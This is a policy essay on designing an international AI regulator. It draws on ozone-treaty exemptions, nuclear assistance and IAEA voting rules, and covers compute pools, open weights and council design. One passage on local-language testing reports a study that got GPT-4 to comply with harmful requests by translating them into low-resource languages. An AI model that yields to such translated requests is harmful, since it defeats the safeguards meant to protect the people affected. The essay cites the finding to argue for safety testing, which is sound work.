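Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* sets out when a country may go on using a banned substance. A use is "essential" only if it meets both of these criteria:

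- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural life.
- No available alternative is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

A country may then produce the substance for that use only if it has taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and any emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks are not enough.

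A government must nominate a use at least nine months before the annual meeting of member states, or six months for halons, which are chemicals used to fight fires. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of experts, then considers how much the country needs and for how long, whether it could cut emissions, and how to make alternatives available sooner. The panel reports at least three months before the meeting, where the member states decide. In later reports, the panel also identifies accepted uses that should no longer qualify.

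The best-known essential use of CFCs was to propel the medicine in asthma inhalers. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered dose inhalers* (1998), manufacturers used about 10,000 tonnes a year to make around 500 million inhalers, or about 20 grams each. A medical purpose alone was not enough to qualify for an exemption. The FDA noted that member states had granted none for nasal steroid sprays containing CFCs since the general ban took effect in industrialised countries in 1996, because patients had alternatives.

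The test for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, was looser. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use was "critical" if losing the gas would cause "significant market disruption" and the user had no feasible alternative that suited the crop. A grower did not have to show a danger to health or safety. The table gives both substances in tonnes. The CFC figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*, and the methyl bromide figures come from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

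| Year | CFCs exempted as essential | Methyl bromide requested as critical |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | No exemptions needed yet |
| 2000 | 8,367 | No exemptions needed yet |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 18,700 |
| 2009 | 682 | 6,244 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 4,044 |
| 2014 | 532 | 484 |
| 2015 | 258 | 917 |
| 2020 | 0 | 111 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2.85 |

The CFC figures include a few other uses, such as the 85 tonnes that members of the Montreal Protocol allowed Russia's aerospace industry in 2014. The increases in 2010 and 2015 coincide with the later phase-out dates for developing countries, which until then had not needed exemptions.

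Affordable replacements for every inhaled treatment took about 20 years to develop, according to *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016) by APCTT, a UN technology centre. For 2008, countries requested 8,298 tonnes of methyl bromide and received permission for 6,990. TEAP, which reviewed the requests, recommended less when it thought alternatives were available or when a country had not shown that they weren't. The last request for methyl bromide came from Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island.

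Another exemption for the same gas has lasted much longer. Countries may use unlimited methyl bromide on traded goods, either against quarantine pests or as a general treatment before shipment, without nominating these uses each year. According to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), countries still used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, whereas nobody requested any for critical uses in 2026. Countries may need the gas against some quarantine pests for a long time, but several alternatives work at least as well for general pre-shipment treatment. In China, heat treatment cut the amount used on wooden packaging from about 300 tonnes a year to 2.

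This comparison supports temporary exemptions, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1* calls "limited, temporary derogations". Users who have to justify their use every year have a reason to look for a substitute. If an AI treaty permanently exempted medical AI, hospitals might keep using risky models long after safer ones could do the work.

### What "unnecessary use" could mean for AI

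An AI regulator might judge a use unnecessary if the model is more capable than the task requires. A clinic that reads X-rays does not need a model that can also break into computers. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes the tightest limits for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants developers to build tools that lack at least one of these. A narrow tool is easier to test and less useful to a thief.

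A general model is often cheaper than ten narrow ones. Once the model exists and runs under its developer's control, letting another hospital use it to summarise letters adds hardly any danger. A rule against excess capability would therefore achieve more if applied before training than after. Article 24 of the United Nations drug convention offers a precedent. It requires a country that plans to produce more opium to consider world need, so as not to cause overproduction. A regulator could likewise ask a developer to show that existing models cannot do the job. Applied strictly, this test would stop most frontier training, because developers cannot say exactly what a new model will be good for until they have built it.

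A use may also be unnecessary because it gives a dangerous capability to someone with no legitimate need for it. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals already grant access to hacking capabilities based on demonstrated need. The maintainer of an operating system can show a need by pointing to the code, which a curious stranger cannot do. But the US Commerce Department's list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 was entirely American, so it left out foreign hospitals and banks, which also have software to repair. An international regulator could apply the same test of need to applicants from any country and hear appeals from those it refused.

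Low value is a poor reason to ban a use of computing power, such as generating endless variations of an advertisement. Generating advertisements is rarely dangerous, and stopping it would help a medical laboratory only if the laboratory then got the chips. Officials would also have to rank the worth of other people's projects, which they have no special ability to do. Low value is a much better reason to deny a project computing power that the regulator itself shares out among members, since the regulator has to set priorities for that anyway.

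Quotas on quantity suit CFCs much better than AI. A tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever releases it, so halving the tonnage halves the harm. With AI, a million people asking a model for recipes may do less harm than one person asking it how to make a virus. The regulator should therefore control who has access to dangerous capabilities and what they can do with them. A yearly quota also makes little sense for model weights, because they aren't used up like a dose of morphine. Anyone with a copy can use it indefinitely and make more copies.

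### A hospital network asks for a restricted biology model

Suppose a hospital network treats 5,000 patients a year who have weakened immune systems and serious viral infections. It wants a restricted model that predicts how mutations change a virus, to help doctors choose drugs for these patients. It would also like to let all its researchers use the model freely. The figures in this case are invented.

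The request to treat patients easily meets the health criterion in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*. The request for researchers does not, because "research" by itself isn't a specific need. The researchers could reapply with a specific question. The regulator might also set aside a small amount of supervised access for exploratory work, since researchers often can't say in advance what they will find.

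The network must then show that it has no feasible alternative. A simple program that looks up known mutations can choose a drug for 4,500 of the patients. Laboratory tests would work for the other 500, but they take weeks, and 400 of those patients cannot wait that long. A safer general biology model might not help either. The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its 2025 model Evo 2, which makes the model safer but less useful for this task. The network therefore has an essential use for 400 cases, or 8% of the patients in its request.

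For AI, the nearest equivalent to an emission is a dangerous capability leaking to someone else. The model's weights should stay on a secure server to minimise that risk. Named specialists would submit the genetic sequence of a patient's virus and receive a list of drugs likely to work. The service would not design new sequences, and it would keep a record of every request.

The regulator also has to check whether existing access could meet the need. If a national health laboratory already has access to the model, the hospitals could send it their 400 cases, or about eight a week, and would need no access of their own.

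On these facts, the regulator should approve the 400 cases for a year, through the national laboratory if possible. It should require the network to share its results so that someone can improve the simple program. If the program could handle half of the cases by the following year, the exemption would shrink to 200.

A nine-month procedure would be too slow in an epidemic. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7*, a country facing an emergency could use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide simply by giving notice, and experts reviewed the use afterwards. An AI regulator could similarly allow a limited number of supervised requests after notice, but not a release of weights.

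The essential-use criteria do not directly cover how dangerous a use is, which is a serious gap when they are applied to AI. Officials who dealt with CFCs already knew roughly how much harm a tonne did. The regulator in this example would also have to compare the benefit to 400 patients with the chance that someone would misuse the model to cause an epidemic. Drug control includes a similar comparison. Member states may put a drug under the strictest controls if its dangers are not offset by "substantial therapeutic advantages" that other drugs lack.

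### Forecasting, favouritism and low claims

Critics can fairly object that nobody can forecast the need for a general-purpose technology. Even a need that sounds simple, such as aviation's need for the fire-extinguishing chemical halon 1301, can be hard to forecast. TEAP expects the world's supply to run out in 2035, give or take four years. Countries might then have to nominate aviation as an essential use, but TEAP warns that no individual country will be able to work out its aviation needs each year. A health ministry would find it much harder to estimate its need for a model that can do thousands of tasks. Nor could anyone have listed the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw as a reason to need Mythos Preview, since nobody knew it existed.

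Supplementary estimates and emergency allowances help only when someone notices a need. This seems to be a decisive objection to national quotas for general-purpose AI as a whole. It is a weaker objection to requiring users to show a need for a few dangerous abilities, such as building exploits or altering viruses, because their legitimate users are easier to identify and the regulator can judge each request without forecasting total demand.

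Another worry is that officials would choose which companies succeed. The older regimes somewhat favoured established producers and users. Under the United Nations convention, countries that had exported opium in the ten years before 1961 could continue exporting it, while newcomers had to notify an international body of their plans. The methyl bromide test probably also helped growers who already depended on the gas, since they could most easily show that losing it would disrupt a market.

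A regulator can reduce this bias by approving a use instead of a user. If one bank were allowed to use a model to repair its payment software, any bank with similar software and adequate security could do the same. Officials would still favour familiar uses, because applicants can document those best. But there would be favouritism without a regulator too, since developers already choose between customers under their own rules.

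The morphine figures are the best evidence for the objection that poor countries would claim too little. A ministry that bases its estimate on past use will ask for little if its hospitals have had little. The hospitals then have no reason to train staff, so use stays low and so does the next estimate. Morphine use in poorer countries has recently risen by an average of about 15% a year, and at that rate a country at Namibia's level would take more than five years to reach the Board's minimum. AI could follow the same pattern, because a ministry that has never used an advanced model may not know what to ask for.

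The regulator could respond by setting a minimum allowance based on population, disease rates and the number of hospitals. Countries could ask for more but would not have to prove a need for the minimum. The United Nations convention already lets the Board make estimates for countries that file none, so this would extend an existing power to countries that file very low ones. Even with a minimum allowance, a hospital would still go without the service if it lacked the money to pay for it or staff trained to use it.

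## What members receive: technical help, computing power and shared benefits

To promote AI as well as restrict it, a regulator has to give its members support such as money, equipment and training, not just permission. Governments will also want to know what they receive in return for the limits they accept.

A member that receives this kind of help may cheat and keep what it was given, or the help itself may make the member more dangerous. Seventy years of civil nuclear assistance provide some evidence on both risks.

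### Nuclear technology in return for safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on their civil nuclear work. In return, Article IV obliges members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The five nuclear powers also promise to pursue disarmament.

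The IAEA helps its members through a technical cooperation programme, which in recent years has supported about 150 countries and territories. The voluntary fund behind it has a target of roughly €100 million a year, or less than €1 million per recipient. Little of this goes towards power stations. A typical project buys a radiotherapy machine and trains the staff to use it, or helps farmers breed hardier crops. In the 1990s, the agency helped wipe out the tsetse fly in Zanzibar by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

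In practice, the help depends less on good behaviour than the treaty suggests. Any member of the IAEA can apply, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office calculated that the programme had given about $55 million over a decade to Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all of which the US listed as sponsors of terrorism.

The IAEA can stop helping a member, but this may not change the member's behavior much. In March 2007, after the Security Council had imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's board suspended 22 projects there. The sanctions resolution allowed help with food, farming, medicine and safety to continue. Iran kept enriching uranium, which is unsurprising because the suspended projects were worth very little compared with what it had already spent on enrichment.

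Some help can't be taken back. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, which India called a peaceful explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the reactor kept running until 2010.

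### Whether peaceful help spread weapons

The Indian case might be an exception, so political scientists have looked for a general pattern. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for such things as wealth and military disputes, he found that countries that had received more help were more likely in any given year to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He argues that having reactors and trained engineers makes a bomb cheaper to build, so leaders are more tempted when a rival threatens them. Even help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood.

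Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so the chance that any one country will start a programme in a given year is tiny, and even a large relative increase can look trivial. If technical help tripled this chance from 0.2% to 0.6%, to use invented numbers, the risk over 40 years would rise from about 8% to about 21%. Because weapons programmes are so rare, reclassifying a few countries could also change the statistics noticeably.

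In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) separated the IAEA's projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel and handling it after use, from the rest of its assistance. Countries that received fuel-cycle help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, because its statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The finding doesn't justify ending unrelated help, such as the supply of radiotherapy machines.

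Miller (2017) makes the contrary case in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finding that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than countries without them. He accepts that such programmes give a country more technical capacity, but argues that they also have political effects that work against proliferation. Foreign governments watch a country with a power programme more closely, so they are more likely to notice a secret weapons project. The country also has more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, but dropped the plan after the United States threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor.

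These studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counted agreements, many of which covered research or training and never led to a power station, while Miller looked at power programmes. They do disagree about whether the political effects are strong enough to cancel out the technical ones. A government that already wants a bomb also has good reason to ask for reactors and fuel-cycle training, so the help may partly be a result of the ambition rather than a cause of it. Fuhrmann could control for military threats but not for secret intentions, which nobody can measure.

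The safest reading for an AI body is that the kind of help matters. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that countries that received the most sensitive nuclear help, such as plants for making bomb material, were more likely to acquire weapons. The AI equivalent is whatever lets a member build or alter powerful models for itself. By Miller's argument, a benefit restrains a member only if the member has come to rely on it and somebody else can still cut it off. By that standard, a one-off gift of chips is among the worst benefits to offer.

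### The offers made so far

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts the exchange used in nuclear governance to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems widely. They would also coordinate, for example through export controls on chips, to stop non-members from undercutting these commitments. The founding members would control much of the chip supply chain, so they could grant or withhold chips.

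The UN's plans are more open to everyone and much less like an exchange. In 2024 governments asked Secretary-General António Guterres to propose voluntary ways to fund AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. His July 2025 report aimed to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Guterres said the help could include computing credits, shared regional centres and fellowships (United Nations). In February 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for a global fund, which he said was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (UN India).

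The fund's three billion dollars would equal more than twenty years of the IAEA's technical cooperation fund at its present annual target, but no one has paid the money in. The Bridgetown Call to Action, which came out of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. It contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors for the fund, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Because it is a political appeal, it also can't require recipients of help to accept limits.

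Even a country with no frontier developers has limits worth offering. It could promise to register large purchases of chips, admit inspectors to its data centres, and refuse to host undeclared training runs. If enough countries made those promises, a developer trying to escape regulation would have far fewer places to go. Similarly, most countries that renounced nuclear weapons in 1968 could not have built one at the time, but their promises became more valuable as their industries grew.

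The main kinds of help differ a great deal in how well they would survive a breach of those promises.

| Benefit | Can the body withdraw it? | Does it hand over dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to models | Yes, within minutes | Little, if the supervision works |
| Shared pools of chips | From users, but hardly from the host | Potentially a lot |
| Safety tests in local languages | No, but there is little need to | Only details of unrepaired weaknesses |
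| Training people | No | Depends on the skill |
| A share of income | Future payments only | Not directly |

### Supervised access to models

Under supervised access, a member's hospitals, schools and ministries would use models that stay on a developer's computers. The agency would pay for the use and agree on the conditions. This is by far the easiest benefit to withdraw. It resembles the leased reactor fuel of the 1946 plan, except that a country keeps leased fuel on its own soil. A member could still train a smaller model on the models' answers or get around the safeguards, but the developer can at least watch for both.

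The ease of withdrawal also makes governments wary. The American order of June 2026 left foreign users without two of Anthropic's models for 18 days through no fault of their own. A health ministry may therefore decline to build its services on a model that someone in another country can switch off. Sending patients' records abroad is another worry.

At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier developer's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). A buyer could use this switch to protect itself against a dangerous product, and an agency could still have its own switch to withhold models from countries that cheat. But Mottley's switch would not help a country keep a service running.

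An agency could make its power to cut off service less frightening by limiting its use. The sanctions on Iran suggest one limit, keeping medical and safety uses going while suspending the rest. The agency could also require a finding by its inspectors and a period of notice before suspending service, except in an emergency. These protections weaken the threat somewhat, but without them few governments would rely on the service enough for the threat to matter.

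### Shared pools of chips

Participants at Bridgetown wanted countries in each region to share graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, so that every country had at least some computing power. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would cooperate to provide them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gomes cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, and GPUs in 30 of them. China and the United States together had 49 cloud regions with GPUs, while the rest of the world had 52.

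A pool of computing power gives a country more independence than a foreign developer's service. The country's researchers could adapt a model to a local language or keep medical records within the region. The danger is that they could also train models. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100 chip, half of a $3 billion fund would buy about 48,000 chips, or nearly 10,000 for each of five regions. At realistic speeds, each regional pool could perform 10^24 operations, the level at which MIRI's ban would begin, in about three days. Reaching 10^26, the threshold in California's law, would take about ten months.

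Sharing the pool provides some protection here. If one project took over the whole pool for ten months, the other members would notice because they would lose their shares. A three-day takeover would be easier to hide among thousands of ordinary jobs. The operator should therefore cap the total computation that any one project can use, count repeated runs on the same weights together, and refer any project that would exceed the cap to the licensing body.

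The agency could close the account of a member that cheated, but this wouldn't stop a country that hosts a computing pool, since its police could seize the site. Spreading the pools across regions, as the 1946 consultants proposed for atomic plants, would limit what any one host could gain by seizing the pool on its territory.

The choice of host country matters more than the price of electricity. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled the trade in computing services across 85 countries and found that production costs differed by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Stable regulation, enforceable data rules and access to finance mattered more. Lokshin was studying whether poorer countries could export computing power, but an agency that wanted a trustworthy host could also conclude that it would lose little by passing over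 the cheapest site.

Better chips might make it possible to revoke even the host's access. Gomes describes chips that check an operating licence without an internet connection and slow down or stop when it expires. An agency could then cut off a host just by not renewing the licence. However, chips already in use would keep running for years with few or no such controls, and Gomes concedes that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from buying the new chips. He wants every shutdown to be approved by several parties and publicly recorded. That would reassure a host that no single government could shut down the chips its hospitals use, but it would also let allies of a country that broke the rules delay its punishment.

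Poorer countries may have better options than acquiring chips. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that, because of their high public debts, these countries can gain more by helping businesses adopt AI than by paying for costly industrial policies. A regional pool is cheaper than a national one, but its chips still need replacing every few years. If the fund paid only for the first set, its members might be left with an expensive building and obsolete machines.

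### Testing, training and income

Models tend to be weaker and less safe in languages that appear rarely in their training data. According to allAfrica, the UN's scientific panel on AI says this applies to languages from Africa to the Caribbean and recommends that countries test systems in their own languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They got OpenAI's GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests by trying each one in several languages, compared with under 1% in English. Newer models may do better, but checking that requires someone who speaks the language.

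Local testing is an unusually good benefit for a regulator that both promotes and restricts AI. A clinic in Durban learns whether it can trust a model's advice in Zulu, and the regulator learns about a gap in the safeguards that anyone in the world could exploit. The regulator could not take the results back from a member that later cheated, but most would have little military value to that member. The exception is detailed instructions for defeating a safeguard, which testers should give to the developer before publishing them.

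Training people is harder to judge. The UN already supports a network of 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to WAM (2026). Low-income countries have a severe shortage of specialists, with only six teams that respond to cyberattacks and similar incidents, compared with 500 in high-income countries (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)). But nobody can withdraw a skill once someone has learned it, and Fuhrmann's results on nuclear scientists are a reason not to assume that training is harmless.

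An agency can still choose which skills it teaches. Training doctors to spot a model's mistakes adds almost no danger. Incident responders have to learn how attackers work, but in a country with no responders, training the first few adds far more safety than danger. Teaching people to run large training jobs is closer to helping a country with the nuclear fuel cycle, and an agency could reasonably limit that course to people who will work at declared and inspected sites.

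Sharing income does not require handing over any technology. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Under one illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with profits of $2 trillion would owe 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion. A company with profits of $90 billion would owe nothing, so the clause would pay out only if profits rose to a level they may never reach.

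An agency could easily stop payments to a member that cheated, but the member might already have spent earlier payments on chips. If governments received a share of the profits from frontier models, even members that followed the rules would have a financial reason to vote to approve those models. The rule that inspectors' pay should not depend on what they approve would therefore apply to voting states too. A fixed payment to every member, regardless of which models the agency licensed that year, would be safer than a share of profits.

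### Whether restricting open-weight models makes the world less safe

The benefits described so far all leave someone else with some control, but a country that downloads an open-weight model can keep using it without anyone's permission. Gomes argued in April 2026 that this makes such models one of the main routes to AI for countries without advanced chips. If rich countries restrict them without offering an alternative, he expects more unsupervised use and a move to providers outside Western regulation.

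Gomes compares three policies. Restriction alone drives AI use out of sight. Restriction with alternatives, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, keeps more of it where auditors can see it, though determined evaders still leave. Gomes prefers the third, in which developers publish weights widely and chips check how people run them.

The argument against leaving countries with nothing is strong, and it supports the agency's duty to promote AI as well as any other argument in this field. It is much more doubtful that it also supports releasing the weights of the most capable models. Gomes says that countries without GPUs can run only smaller models on ordinary servers, so restricting the largest open-weight models would take away models that most of these countries could not run anyway. They would still lose indirectly, because developers often train small models on the answers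 of large ones. Countries with some GPUs would lose more.

The chip-based safeguards that Gomes relies on also aren't ready. Secure hardware that protects a running model exists today, but most of it depends on ordinary processors, and GPUs were on average about 12 times faster in tests he cites. This hardware suits small models, which can also run on a laptop without safeguards. If developers published powerful weights before suitable chips were common, the weights would still be available when the chips arrived.

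Defenders of open weights can answer that supervised services create dependence. Gomes points out that relying on a foreign service is still dependence, even when the service is cheap. He cites figures showing that the cost of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, which makes subsidised access far more affordable. He also concedes that restrictions can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities.

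That concession suggests a workable division. An agency could support open release of models that have passed tests for the most dangerous abilities, and pay to adapt them to local languages and ordinary hardware. It would offer supervised access to models that failed, with the protections against arbitrary cut-offs described above. Countries could then use frontier models, although the models they could own outright would be some way behind. This arrangement seems better for most of them if they receive the subsidised access, but Gomes's objection still holds if the fund stays empty.

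### Safety research as a shared benefit

Safety research, one possible benefit of membership, might serve both aims without any bargain. A method that makes models more reliable helps both the hospital that uses them and the regulator that worries about them, and one country can use it without leaving less for others. In a statement that appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of scientists asks governments to treat AI safety as a public good. Better tests also let a regulator approve more projects.

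Critics reply that much safety research also makes models more capable. Their standard example is a technique in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like those the raters prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI follow human intentions. When OpenAI applied it to language models in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique then helped turn language models into very popular products. A regulator that had funded this work to slow a dangerous race might have sped it up instead.

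Safety improvements are also hard to measure. Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety tests rise closely with a model's general ability. A laboratory could therefore take money for safety research, build a more powerful model, and truthfully report that its safety score had improved. A more obedient model also obeys whoever steals it, so it is not safer for everybody.

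These objections apply much more strongly to some projects than to others. Methods for detecting an undeclared training run, or for protecting model weights from theft, do little to make a model more capable. Reports of serious incidents and near misses, which Guterres asked countries to share more openly (Xinhua), mostly help others avoid the same mistakes. An agency could fund this work first and publish it freely. For research that changes how models behave, the agency could ask whether safety improved more than the gain in capability would predict, and have someone other than the developer measure both.

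## Who decides, who joins, and where governments stand

An international regulator's members would have to vote on its limits, exemptions and inspections. The voting rules could favour promoting or restricting AI even if the charter gave both aims equal weight. They would also affect who joins, because a country that expects to lose important votes has good reason to stay out.

### How a voting rule can favour one aim

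Suppose a council of 15 members can tighten a limit by a simple majority, or 8 votes, but needs two-thirds, or 10 votes, to loosen it. If each member independently supports a proposal with probability s, the chance that at least k of the n members support it is

P = Σ C(n, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. The last column of the table shows a council of two members who must both agree.

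| Chance that each member supports a proposal | Passes with 8 of 15 | Passes with 10 of 15 | Passes with 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15% | 25% |
| 60% | 79% | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 94% | 64% |

Suppose that over several years the 15 members consider ten proposals to tighten the limit by one step and ten to loosen it by one step, and each member has a 60% chance of supporting any given proposal. About eight of the tightening proposals and four of the loosening ones would pass. The limit would end up about four steps stricter, even though members were equally likely to support either kind. If the two required majorities were swapped, it would end up about four steps looser. Real governments vote in blocs, which narrows the gap between the two pass rates. If all 15 always voted together, there would be no gap.

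The result also depends on what happens when a vote fails. A member with a veto can keep training legal if the council must vote to restrict it, or keep it illegal if the council must vote to approve it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, any member may request a surprise inspection of another, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. If three-quarters had to approve each inspection instead, far fewer would go ahead, even if members' opinions were the same.

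Deadlock also favors one side. Training methods keep improving, so a fixed compute limit becomes looser in effect every year. Members who want a looser limit may only have to block changes and wait.

### Three councils compared

The IAEA reserves some board seats for members with advanced nuclear technology. The outgoing board gives them to the ten most advanced members, and to the most advanced member in any of eight regions that those ten don't cover. The General Conference, where every member has one vote, elects 22 more by region. The board now has 35 members with one vote each, and it decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting.

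No member of the board has a veto. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and either could have blocked a similar resolution in the Security Council. But the board has much less power to impose new limits. In 1997 it approved a model agreement for more intrusive inspections, which applies only to countries that accept it, while the rest keep their old obligations.

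The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI starts with the United States and China as the only members of its executive council. Both must agree before the council can act, and either can veto a decision by the agreement's technical body. Scher and colleagues say a two-member council reflects geopolitical realities and can change the rules faster than a larger one. The council could add members later.

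The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It has a broader council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat, and ten other countries win two-year terms in regionally balanced elections. No member has a veto, so the other 13 could outvote the United States and China. Unlike the IAEA's board, the council reserves no seats for technically important countries, so the Netherlands and South Korea, which are vital to the chip supply chain, could both be absent.

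| Body | To tighten a limit | To loosen a limit | If members disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board majority, then each country's consent | The same | Existing obligations continue |
| Scher and colleagues | Director at once for 30 days, then the US and China together | The US and China together, though the technical body can grant exemptions unless either objects | Existing limits continue |
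| If Anyone Builds It | Director at once for 30 days, then a majority of those voting | The same majority for a general limit, but two-thirds for an exemption | Existing limits continue |

The directors in both AI drafts may use their 30-day power only if "inaction poses a security risk", which suits a sudden danger. After that, either country could end the change under the US-China council. Under the treaty draft, the members try for a day to reach consensus and then vote on whether to keep it. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended and nobody abstained, six votes could keep a new worldwide limit.

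The director's power favours restriction in practice, though neither draft limits it to tightening. A director could raise the limit for 30 days by arguing that defenders urgently needed a better model to repair software. Developers could do a lot of training in that time, and nobody could undo it. Neither draft forbids reissuing a lapsed change, so a director might also keep a stricter limit in place for months without the council's approval.

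Under the treaty draft, the council needs a two-thirds majority to exempt one kind of medical AI from the limits, but only a simple majority to raise the limits for everybody. Eight members who had failed to win an exemption for X-ray models could therefore try to raise the general limit instead, which would be much more dangerous. However, the director has to propose the increase, and a very large one might count as a change to the treaty's purpose, which needs an amendment.

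Under the US-China council, either country could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. To partly make up for this, Scher and colleagues would let both countries use their own intelligence services and give them everything the technical body learns. Other countries would have no veto. Brazil, for example, would have no vote on an inspection but would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours if the US and China agreed to inspect it.

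Both drafts let any member take the most drastic measures, called "Protective Actions", without a prior vote if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. These measures include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, and are supposed to be a last resort. The council reviews the action afterwards, but it could never rule against the United States or China because it needs the consent of both.

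A body with a dual mandate could keep the director's power to tighten limits quickly, since a short pause is usually reversible. Any such change should lapse after 30 days unless a majority confirms it, and the director should need new evidence to reissue it. Raising and lowering a limit permanently should require the same majority. A larger majority makes sense for irreversible decisions, such as allowing the release of a dangerous model's weights.

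### Changing the rules and leaving

The founding states would have to choose the voting rules carefully, because changing them later would be very hard. In 1999 the IAEA's members approved an amendment to enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43. Two-thirds of all members must accept it before it takes effect, and the IAEA points out that the number required rises whenever another country joins. The amendment had still not entered into force by August 2025, according to the IAEA's page on amendments. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026), in a history of earlier disputes over board seats, calls one round of talks "Consultations Without End".

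The treaty draft would be even harder to amend. A third of the members must support considering an amendment, and then every member must accept it. If 150 states joined and each independently had a 99% chance of accepting, the amendment would have only a 22% chance of passing. If the council recommends an amendment, silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, so slow governments wouldn't block it, but a single objection still would.

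The Montreal Protocol is more flexible. Its members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical they already control by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, though in practice members have normally reached consensus first. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only countries that ratify it. An AI charter could likewise allow a fast vote to adjust an existing limit but require ratification for a new kind of restriction.

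Under the treaty draft, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, move its large chip clusters out of its territory or destroy them. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards. These terms close a loophole that would let a country leave the treaty and then build what it restricts. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But a government that would have to give up its large chip clusters to leave will think much harder about joining.

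### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than an international council that would judge individual projects. The organization would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI, and its enforcement of them, met international standards. National regulators would deal with the companies.

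Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to comply. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification. Members would then already have the restrictions in force when another country lost its certificate, and would have to act deliberately to keep trading with it.

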